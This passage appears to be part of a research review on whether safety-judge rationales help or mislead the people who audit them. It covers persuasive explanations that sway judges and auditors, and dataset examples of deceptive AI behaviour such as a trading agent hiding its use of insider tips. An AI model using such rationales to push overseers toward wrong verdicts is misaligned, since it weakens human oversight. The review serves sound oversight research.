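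A model found more omissions when its instructions were more specific. When asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, it found 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean reasoning. With definitions of the three flaws, it found 79% of omissions at the same false-alarm rate. When prompted to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean reasoning.

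Suppose 10 of 100 rationales omit something important and the rest are clean. The prompt with definitions would flag about 26 rationales, 8 of them correctly. The prompt aimed at omissions would flag 54, 9 of them correctly, so it would catch one more omission but raise 27 more false alarms.

Other studies point to the same weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys caught 71% to 86% of wrongly added items but only 10% to 15% of missing ones. *AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests this may be because models process text by attending to what is there, and they can't attend to a gap. Models did substantially better when a placeholder marked where text was missing, but someone checking a rationale doesn't know where the gap is.

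In tests on clinical notes, Fox and colleagues found a more practical remedy, which is to have a model list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one. Their judges could usually tell a note with a false or added statement from the correct version, but did little better than chance when the difference was a missing fact. The best ordinary scoring design caught 8.3% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of complete notes. One version of the fact-listing method caught 24.6% with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2%.

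For the moss reply, the list would include the boiling water, the brush and the sand, and the checker would find none of them in the rationale for "refused". The approach seems promising, but it is extrapolated from medical notes, where even the better version missed most omissions. Listing the useful instructions in a reply is also most of what a model must do to score the reply afresh.

### When the rationale persuades the checker

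A checking model can also accept a wrong verdict because the argument for it sounds good. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that read images as well as text. Their benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The researchers kept each image, question and proposed answer fixed and changed only the explanation.

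On the main set of 180 questions, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation. A plain explanation lowered this to 29.7%, and step-by-step reasoning to 28.6%. Arguments written with persuasion techniques were no more convincing than plain explanations. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was attached. When filler text replaced the explanation, they accepted only 10%, so the format alone can't account for most of the reversals.

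The judges also accepted more right answers. Their wrongful rejections fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with plain explanations, and overall accuracy dropped by less than two points. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, $d'$, from its general readiness to accept answers, which rises as the criterion $c$ falls:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\right]$$

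Here $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers rejected, $R_r$ is the share of right answers rejected, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. With the average rates above, a plain explanation raises $d'$ only from about 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from about -0.46 to -0.84, so the explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

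The effect of seeing explanations varied by judge. The share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by about 20 points on average for small open models, and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, one slightly and the other clearly, although Luna did worse on a separate dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point, so a team would have to test such a prompt on its own judge.

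*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar split with text alone. On one set of factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of wrong answers when it saw the reasoning behind them, up from 50% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 8%, down from 29%, but it also rejected 44% of right answers, up from 9%. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers.

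Both experiments tested explanations of answers to factual questions, not rationales for safety verdicts. Still, a model has a similar task when it checks another judge's verdict of "refused" with that judge's rationale in its prompt. It can avoid being influenced by the rationale if it scores the reply first, but it may still have the same blind spots as the first judge, as safety judges often do.

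## Do people correct more AI errors on safety tasks when they see AI answers and rationales?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people corrected far fewer of a model's errors on safety tasks when they had AI help. Crowd workers and AI models answered the same 3,957 questions. On 12.7% of the questions, groups of three people without AI help were right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong.

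This is the closest evidence so far to an audit of safety scores, because several tasks involve judging what an AI system did or should do. But the raters answered each question themselves instead of checking a judge's verdict, and they never scored a chatbot's answer for harm or refusal.

### The questions and the two kinds of help

The questions came from eight datasets. In some, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Others covered factual knowledge, reasoning, users' preferences between two replies, and cases where law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, three per question in each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the group's answer.

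In one condition, raters had no AI help. In another, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose the final answer. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's ranking and confidence so that raters would not simply defer to the answer it ranked first.

In the last condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It often left very little, and on a cultural knowledge dataset it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The candidate answers are closer to what an auditor reads because each comes with an argument.

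### Fewer corrections, with either kind of help

The table splits the groups' accuracy by whether the model that supplied the help answered the question correctly in a separate test. The first row can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Questions | No help | Sonnet's candidate answers | No help | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
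| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

(The "no help" groups are the same in both halves, but Sonnet and Gemini made different errors.)

With candidate answers, accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and fell by 16.1 where it was wrong. Overall accuracy barely moved.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on the dataset about treating groups of people differently. Unaided groups correctly answered 37.9% of its 58 held-out questions, compared with 84.5% for Sonnet and 69.0% for groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers. The questions draw on legislation and medical sources that most crowd workers don't know. An auditor who lacks the expertise to score an answer could benefit in the same way, although the groups here would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of Sonnet's answers.

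Candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, probably because the version of Sonnet that wrote them could not search the web. Unaided raters may have looked things up, but the study did not record whether they did.

The robot tasks are the closest to harm scoring. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with candidate answers. Groups with candidate answers would approve about 19 of 100 unsafe plans instead of 10, although their accuracy on safe plans rose.

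Sonnet's own answers fit this pattern. Among tasks with specified objects and actions, unaided groups refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that the groups accepted. Sonnet also accepted 15 safe tasks that the groups refused, and refused only 1 that they accepted. Seeing Sonnet's candidate answers seems to have made people's decisions more like Sonnet's, and therefore less cautious. A judge that over-reports harm might instead push auditors towards false alarms.

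### An argument for each answer

Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so raters could see a rationale for each. Fok and Weld expected such explanations to help, and in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, notes on every option helped students recover from wrong advice. But in the study by Shi and colleagues, people judging whether an AI's message was deceptive were 6.2 points less accurate when they saw candidate answers.

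Raters rarely chose the right candidate when Sonnet preferred a wrong one. Among responses that picked a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% were right on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. A random choice between two candidates would be right half the time. Some of these questions may have been hard for people, but the low rates suggest that raters could still tell which candidate the model preferred when its ranking was hidden, possibly from the rationales.

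In one example, a trading agent bought shares after several insider tips. It then told its manager that it had not acted directly on the tips but had taken them into account. The reference label is "not deceptive", because the message discloses the tips' role, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's rationale for "deceptive" was that the message "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", while its rationale for "not deceptive" mentioned only "partial disclosure". All three raters who saw these rationales answered "deceptive", but they were less confident than the unaided raters.

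The researchers picked this example because every rater with help got it wrong, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. It also suggests why the LSAT result may not carry over to safety tasks. Safety rubrics often depend on words like "obscures", and whether a partly candid message "obscures" something is a matter of judgement.

### When accuracy rises as corrections fall

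Whether this kind of help raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If $e$ is the model's error rate, candidate answers change accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$\Delta = 7.3\,(1 - e) - 16.1\,e$$

This is positive when

$$e < \frac{7.3}{7.3 + 16.1} \approx 0.31$$

Overall accuracy fell slightly because Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, just above the break-even point. On the subtasks, Gemini was wrong on about 37%, below the break-even point of about 44%, and accuracy rose.

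Many judge models are wrong on far fewer than 31% of items. Suppose a judge gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong on a two-label test. If auditors behaved like the raters in this study, the results would be as follows.

| | No help | Candidate answers with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts corrected (of 100) | 37 | 21 |
| Right verdicts overturned (of 900) | 213 | 148 |
| Correct final labels (of 1,000) | 724 | 773 |

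With help, auditors label 49 more items correctly but miss 16 more of the judge's errors. Balanced accuracy, which gives the judge's right and wrong verdicts equal weight, falls from about 57% to 52%. The share of overturned verdicts that were actually wrong also falls slightly, from 15% (37 of 250) to 12% (21 of 169).

Both groups end with fewer than the 900 correct labels an auditor would get by accepting every verdict unread. Trained auditors should overturn far fewer correct verdicts than these raters, so the table illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict the results of a real audit.

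The 31% break-even error rate also depends on how the results are aggregated. It comes from the answers of three-person groups, with every question counting equally. Shi and colleagues also report results for individual raters, with each dataset counting equally. In those results, accuracy rises by 10.7 points where Sonnet was right and falls by 12.6 where it was wrong, so the break-even error rate is about 46%. A judge with a 10% error rate is well below both figures.

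A larger uncertainty is whether the two changes would be the same with a more accurate judge. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so errors were common. When errors are rare, auditors may check less, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Either would lower the catch rate further.

The extra agreement helps a team little if it already has the judge's verdicts. Shi and colleagues combined raters' answers with the model's by keeping the model's answer unless the rater's confidence, after a statistical adjustment, was higher. This removed most of the benefit of help on questions the model got right, because the rule usually chose the model's answer anyway. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen candidate answers than when they had not. The corresponding loss for Gemini's subtasks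 was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

### Why the rationales may not be to blame

Raters saw candidate answers and rationales together, and no group saw the answers alone, so the answers by themselves might have caused the whole drop in corrections. Buçinca and colleagues' carbohydrate experiment also had no answers-only group.

Shi and colleagues describe the results for aided and unaided raters as differences between conditions, not as effects of the help. They ran the conditions as separate studies on a recruitment platform in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The groups could therefore have differed in skill, care or willingness to trust AI.

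This matters most for the robot tasks, where only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, about 175 each, and 21 people made the judgements with candidate answers. A few unusually careful people in the first group could explain much of the drop from 89.7% to 81.2%.

But a difference in care can't easily explain the main pattern. A less careful group should do worse on all questions, whereas the groups with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The same pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help. We would expect this if people moved towards the model's answers, although a group that happened to trust AI more could have exaggerated the effect.

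The split by "model right" and "model wrong" is also imperfect, because it is based on the model's answers in a separate test, not on the advice that raters saw. On the factual questions, the tested version of Sonnet could search the web and got 81% of the held-out items right. Candidate answers lowered the groups' accuracy on those items by 27 points. Sonnet missed only 19% of the items, so the candidate answers must also have lowered accuracy on some that it got right. The 7.3-point gain therefore includes questions on which the advice was probably bad. Showing people the model's actual answers might have produced a bigger gain.

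Some reference labels are also debatable. The researchers required labels to be at least 90% accurate, so almost 400 could be wrong, and these would tend to look like model errors. For the 800 questions about preferred replies, a "wrong" answer means only that the rater disagreed with the user in the original conversation, and the raters could not see the earlier part of that conversation.

Shi and colleagues disclose two mistakes that they found and fixed. On one dataset, older data had included about seven answers per question in the unaided condition but three in the other conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this had reversed the apparent effect of help. On the cultural-knowledge questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their formatting but almost none of the answers from people with subtasks, which accounted for most of the subtasks'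 apparent advantage there.

### A related study without the drop

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found that candidate answers did not reduce corrections. Participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. Shi and colleagues adapted their methods from this study, and the two studies share nine authors, so they are not fully independent.

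Xu and colleagues offered help only on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They report results for 122 of these questions, 76 of which the model had answered incorrectly.

| Questions | No help | Two candidate answers | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (-2.2 to 12.7) |

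In both studies, AI assistance helped people much more when the AI was right. When it was wrong, Shi and colleagues found a large drop in people's performance, while Xu and colleagues found no significant change.

One possible reason is that people in the earlier study got only 19.3% of those questions right without help, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. That would explain at most part of the difference, because candidate answers cut accuracy by 44% of its starting value in the later study. The same proportional cut in the earlier study would be about 8.5 points, which is outside the interval.

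The help itself was probably better. GPT-5-mini could search the web and run code when it wrote the two candidates, and it was unsure of its first choice on these questions, so the second may have been right fairly often. The results support this. When the AI had got a question wrong, people who adopted one of its suggestions were still right 22.0% of the time, so some of the suggestions must have been right. People who rejected the suggestions did somewhat better, at 28.9%, but they may have been more skilled or had easier questions.

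The later study also included confident model errors. In one, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference label is "deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet assigned a 95% probability to "not deceptive" and 5% to "deceptive". Raters could not see these probabilities, but two of the three who saw the rationales chose "not deceptive".

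A team that audits only a judge's low-confidence verdicts will miss its confident errors. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on their three deception datasets.

The earlier result is also less certain, since only 46 people saw the candidate answers and the interval includes both a small fall in corrections and a useful gain. It is less directly about safety too, because just 17 of the 122 questions were about deception. Still, the result shows that a drop in corrections is not inevitable, especially when the model's confidence is low and it can look things up.

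Both studies also tested subtasks, and in the earlier study the subtasks failed on safety questions for a different reason. All 17 deception questions ended with a wrong answer. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about gardening, and none asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A judge's summary of a long transcript could fail in the same way, by describing the topic accurately but leaving out the behaviour that matters.

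### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people saw a judge model's rationale when scoring answers for harm or refusal. Several studies come close, but each lacks something important.

In the closest randomised test, from *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged whether 28 chatbot conversations were toxic. Each person saw seven conversations in each of four displays, with the sets of seven randomly assigned to displays. With a recommendation alone, people were right 49.8% of the time, about chance. Adding short AI-written notes raised this to 60.9%. Showing another model's prediction did not help (48.2%), even though that prediction contained more useful information in principle than any other display.

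This is good evidence that short notes about a conversation can improve judgements of harm, but these notes were not judge rationales. The recommendation came from a group of human annotators, and Guo and colleagues trained their model to point out evidence that the recommendation did not account for. A judge's rationale usually supports the verdict beside it. The averages also combine results for right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show whether people caught more errors.

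Two older studies tested explanations for moderating posts written by people. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, people labelled tweets, read GPT-3's explanations and labelled the tweets again. The explanations misled some people about both hateful and harmless tweets, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how many would have changed their labels without the explanations. *BiasX* (2023) compared moderators who saw no explanation, just the name of the targeted group, an explanation written by an expert, or one written by a model. These explanations described the stereotype a post implied and did not justify a judge's verdict.

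Outside safety scoring, studies that separate the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer have found mixed results. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people were right 83.6% of the time when they saw an AI's answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, explanations raised accuracy.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on choosing health innovations, with three displays much like those in the moss example. The 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals with no AI, with a recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and GPT-4 made the recommendations. Lane and colleagues report concerning evidence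 that rationales may lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. The same design would provide the missing test if it replaced the proposals with a judge's harm verdicts and included a reference label for each verdict.

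## Which parts of a judge's output help reviewers, and which mislead them?

A judge's output can include a verdict, a confidence score, quoted passages and an argument, and a team can choose to show auditors only some of these. Fact-checking researchers have tested each part's effect separately. Their participants judged whether statements were true, not whether answers were harmful, so the evidence is indirect. But some of the experiments closely resemble an audit, because a person sees an AI's verdict on AI-written text and can reject it.

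### Ten displays of the same fact-check

The largest of these studies, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), comes from Google DeepMind. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote a short argument about each claim and gave an overall rating. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted outputs and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating.

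The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, while individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the crowd's majority vote was right on 71.3%. The main comparisons use these 280 sentences because a sensible system would pass them to people.

The team then split its pool of crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 active raters each. One group worked without AI help, and each of the other nine saw a different display. All raters could search the web themselves. "Evidence" means verbatim quotations from web pages, always shown with the search results. "Reasoning" means an explanation of whether each claim is accurate, and "judgment" means the AI's rating. The debate display showed two full outputs that argued for opposite ratings. The table gives individual raters'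 accuracy for the main displays.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no judgment | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Judgment alone | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
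| Judgment and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from two published figures. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgment were right 69.8% of the time overall and 86% of the time when the AI was right. If $w$ is their accuracy when it was wrong, then

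$$0.605 \times 86\% + 0.395 \times w = 69.8\%, \qquad w \approx 45\%$$

If the AI's rating were a judge's verdict, this display would have cut the catch rate from about 61% to 45% and the false overturn rate from 29% to 14%. The raters had read several warnings that the AI's output could be misleading.

Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One caption gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the split figures are consistent with 67.3%.) Evidence also did significantly better than debate or judgment with confidence, but its lead over the fuller displays could be due to chance.

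Finding "no clear change" when the AI was wrong also doesn't prove that showing evidence is safe. Judging by the standard errors reported for other displays, a loss of up to about six points would still fit the data on showing evidence.

Evidence alone also scored higher partly because the AI was so often wrong on these sentences. If the judge were right 90% of the time and the two accuracy figures stayed the same, raters would score 82% with evidence, reasoning and judgment, and 78% with evidence alone.

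### Did the reasoning cause the harm?

The table doesn't establish that adding reasoning to a judgment causes overreliance. Overreliance was significant when raters saw a judgment with reasoning and not when they saw a judgment alone, but a significant result and a non-significant one can differ by chance. Raters who saw only the judgment also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, and among the displays without significant overreliance, the lowest p-value was only just above 0.05.

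Jain and colleagues' appendix doesn't directly compare the group that saw only the AI's judgment with the group that also saw its reasoning. For cases where the AI was wrong, the appendix compares each display only with unaided work.

The published coefficients allow a rough version of the test. When the AI was wrong, showing evidence, reasoning and judgment together lowered accuracy by 0.77 on the log-odds scale, while showing a judgment alone lowered it by at most 0.34. The gap of at least 0.43 is probably real, since its standard error should be about 0.18 if the groups were similarly variable. But when both displays also included the AI's confidence, the drops were 0.64 and 0.36. That gap of 0.28 is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

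Even if the gap is real, it would not show that the reasoning caused it, because the fuller display also added search results, quotations and a separate judgment on every claim. With those extra judgments, a rater who disagreed with the AI might face three or four verdicts instead of one. The quotations are an unlikely cause, since they did no measurable harm by themselves. The reasoning, the claim-level judgments and the amount of text could each have contributed.

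### A verdict with and without its reasons

A smaller experiment comes closer to the comparison that auditors need. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to decide whether short messages from tutors to pupils counted as effective praise under a written guideline. GPT-4 had already labelled the messages, written an argument for each label and highlighted the parts that met the standard. GPT-4 therefore acted as a judge model with a rubric, although the messages were written by people and contained nothing harmful.

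Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five displays, and the order of the displays varied. GPT-4 mislabeled four of every 20 messages. About half the participants were trained tutors and half were crowd workers. The table combines the two groups' averages.

| What participants saw | Catch rate | False overturn rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 47% | 24% | 71% |
| Label | 29% | 17% | 72% |
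| Label and highlighting | 28% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and reasoning | 23% | 14% | 74% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 22% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasoning significantly lowered both rates, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. The label cut the catch rate by 18 points, and the reasoning cut it by another six. If judge rationales worked the same way, hiding the rationale but still showing the verdict would recover only about a quarter of the errors that auditors had stopped catching. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this loss, since it was lowest with no label and highest with everything on screen.

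The design may have encouraged trust in the AI, because its first five suggestions were always right. Highlighting was also limited because it marked text that met the standard, which left little to mark when a message lacked the required quality. A refusal judge would have the same difficulty highlighting missing help.

The tutors were no more accurate than the crowd workers when they worked alone, but they were more sceptical of the AI. When shown only its label, tutors accepted 66% of its wrong labels, compared with 76% for crowd workers. Adding the reasoning raised these figures to 75% and 80%, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The reasoning may have weakened the tutors' useful scepticism, though Chen and colleagues did not test whether it affected tutors more than crowd workers.

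With messages this short, participants took longer when they also saw the reasoning. They spent six or seven seconds per message with only the label and 10 to 12 seconds with both.

### When an explanation takes the place of the source

When the source is long, explanations save time but can also do much more harm. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of three kinds of support. Each person checked 15 AI-generated answers to questions about wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were plausible but false answers that the researchers had prompted a model to write.

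One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked out by a standard keyword-search method, and the last had a language model's explanation of the answer. The paper reports how often each group accepted answers and how often it was right. The approximate rates below are derived from those two figures.

| Support | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Time per answer |
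|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The overall accuracies of 86%, 83% and 81% did not differ significantly. People with the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers but almost never rejected a right one. The passages instead made people slightly too suspicious, perhaps because three paragraphs sometimes left out information people needed.

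All three groups saw the AI's answer, so the answer can't account for the difference. But the explanation and passage groups could not open the article, so the result shows what happens when an explanation replaces the source. Auditors normally have the scored output on screen, so the result applies more directly to a reviewer who reads only a judge's summary of a long agent transcript.

The instructions may also have made the explanation seem more independent than it was. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model that followed the prompt more consistently might have misled people more often.

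People did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the passages. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the article group did, rating it 5.4 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

The harm is much less clear when people can see both the explanation and the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation beyond a restatement of the verdict and score. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

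When the AI was wrong, people used its verdict 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant, but each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the explanation of the verdict could have raised overreliance by as much as 12 points or lowered it by as much as four. That range includes a six-point increase like the one in the praise experiment.

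The explanations did change what people read. Without them, 83% of participants opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often seemed sufficient to participants. The equivalent in an audit would be a reviewer who reads only the rationale when the full answer is also available.

### Highlighted words in a live moderation queue

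*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot test of highlighting in real moderation work, which is much closer to harm scoring than fact-checking is. The pilot took place at Google, with human raters who decide whether user-written content breaks the company's policies. A language model judged the content and picked out keywords that explained its verdict. For two weeks, raters who had opted in saw those keywords highlighted in the text.

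Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11 compared with the same raters' previous two weeks, and review time did not change significantly. The raters found more of the violations and raised fewer false alarms, whereas most of the explanations in the experiments above improved one kind of decision and worsened the other.

The design is weak, though. Nobody assigned the highlights at random, and the raters were volunteers who may have liked the idea. Their accuracy could also have risen because they had two more weeks of practice, because the mix of content changed, or because they knew the company was trying something new.

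Each period of the pilot covered more than 500 items. In the live queue that the paper describes, about 90% of reported items turned out to be harmless. If the pilot had the same mix, 500 items would include about 50 violations, and a nine-point rise in recall would mean catching four or five more. That is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value below 0.001, so the pilot may have used many more items or a queue with more violations.

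If a model highlights words only when it detects a possible violation, the presence or absence of highlights also reveals its verdict to the rater. Thomas and colleagues warn that this sort of assistance could bias raters towards agreeing with the model, but the pilot's published results don't show how well raters did when the model was wrong.

### Arguments for both sides, and arguments against

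A rationale supports one verdict, so one remedy is to show the case for the other verdict too. The debate display in the DeepMind study did this, with no measurable benefit. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below that of unaided raters. Raters did not over-rely on either argument, but they also didn't learn anything from them.

Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other display. Their model also had no training in arguing both sides. In earlier experiments that they review, debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and made little difference otherwise. Debate therefore seems more promising when an auditor must decide whether a chemical procedure would work, and lacks some of the information needed, than when an auditor scores a short refusal and already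 has all of it.

Another option is a critique, which only argues against an output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), well before current judge models existed. They asked people to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw up to eight critiques from a model.

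The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so assisted people did not produce more critiques simply by accepting bad ones. But because they wrote more overall, the number of invalid critiques still rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures.

CriticGPT, a later OpenAI model, wrote comments on quoted lines of code, so each objection came with an evidence excerpt. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave these comments to paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors' reviews were more complete than reviews written without help, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Because the contractors deleted many of the model's comments, their reviews had fewer of these problems than the model's own reviews.

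The same researchers ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person reviewing "flawless" answers lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of this gap must come from the critic's choice of which answers to flag. Some may come from critiques that persuaded people to mark down good answers, but the comparison can't show how much.

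A rationale for "harmful" critiques the scored answer by pointing out something wrong with it. These results suggest that such a rationale could help people notice danger they would otherwise overlook. But whenever the judge misses harm, its rationale would be for "not harmful" and would defend the answer. To get a critique in those cases, a team would need a model that argues against the judge's verdict. For the moss reply, that model might write, "The reply tells the user to pour boiling water over the moss and scrub it off, so it does not withhold help."

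That critique would be excellent, but most verdicts are right. If a critic must object to all 100 of a judge's verdicts and 10 are wrong, 90 of its objections will be misguided. Saunders and colleagues found that their model would criticise even a perfect summary when asked, so they had it separately estimate whether an answer had any flaw worth mentioning. An auditor would need a similar filter, which would also make mistakes.

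### What practice and pay changed

Most of these participants were new to the task, whereas an auditor may score hundreds of answers a month. When the DeepMind team returned to the same pool of workers for a third wave, their unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with confidence significantly lowered their accuracy, to 70.0%. The same output without confidence also lowered it, but not significantly.

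Practice is the most obvious explanation for the higher baseline, but there are others. Weaker raters may have left, and some of those who stayed had done fact-checking work for other teams. Raters could also take part in more than one experiment, so some "unaided" raters may have learned from AI help they saw earlier.

The third wave also weakens the study's headline result. The team built a combined system that used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and the majority vote of people otherwise. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences, while the combined system was right on 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw evidence. But the ratings with evidence were collected later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task. When the team collected both kinds of ratings in the same wave, the combined system was right on 90.3% without evidence and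 90.5% with it. Much of the apparent benefit of evidence could therefore have come from practice.

Paying for accuracy did not prevent overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When the AI was wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgment still did much worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus, and the drop was if anything larger than without the bonus. Higher pay had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, where mistakes were easy to see once a person looked. Flaws in an argument about a factual claim are harder to spot, so extra effort may not be enough.

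Effort wasn't lacking in any case. Every form of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them the most.

### From checking facts to scoring harm

Evidence in a fact-check comes from outside the text being checked. A rater can't tell from a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries whether it is true, so a quotation from a nutrition database adds new information. In harm and refusal scoring, most of the evidence is in the answer, which the auditor can already see. An excerpt from the answer can help the auditor find the relevant passage but adds no information, so it should be less useful than the web quotations were, except perhaps in long transcripts.

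How the model chooses the excerpt also matters. The DeepMind fact-checker looked for material that supported or contradicted each claim before rating it. The passages about wildlife came from a keyword search, which involved no verdict. Jain and colleagues point out that some of their AI's evidence may have been sound even where its final rating was wrong, which would explain why the evidence did no harm. But a judge that quotes passages to justify its verdict might quote only the apology in the moss reply. None of these experiments tested excerpts that a model had picked only to support a wrong verdict.

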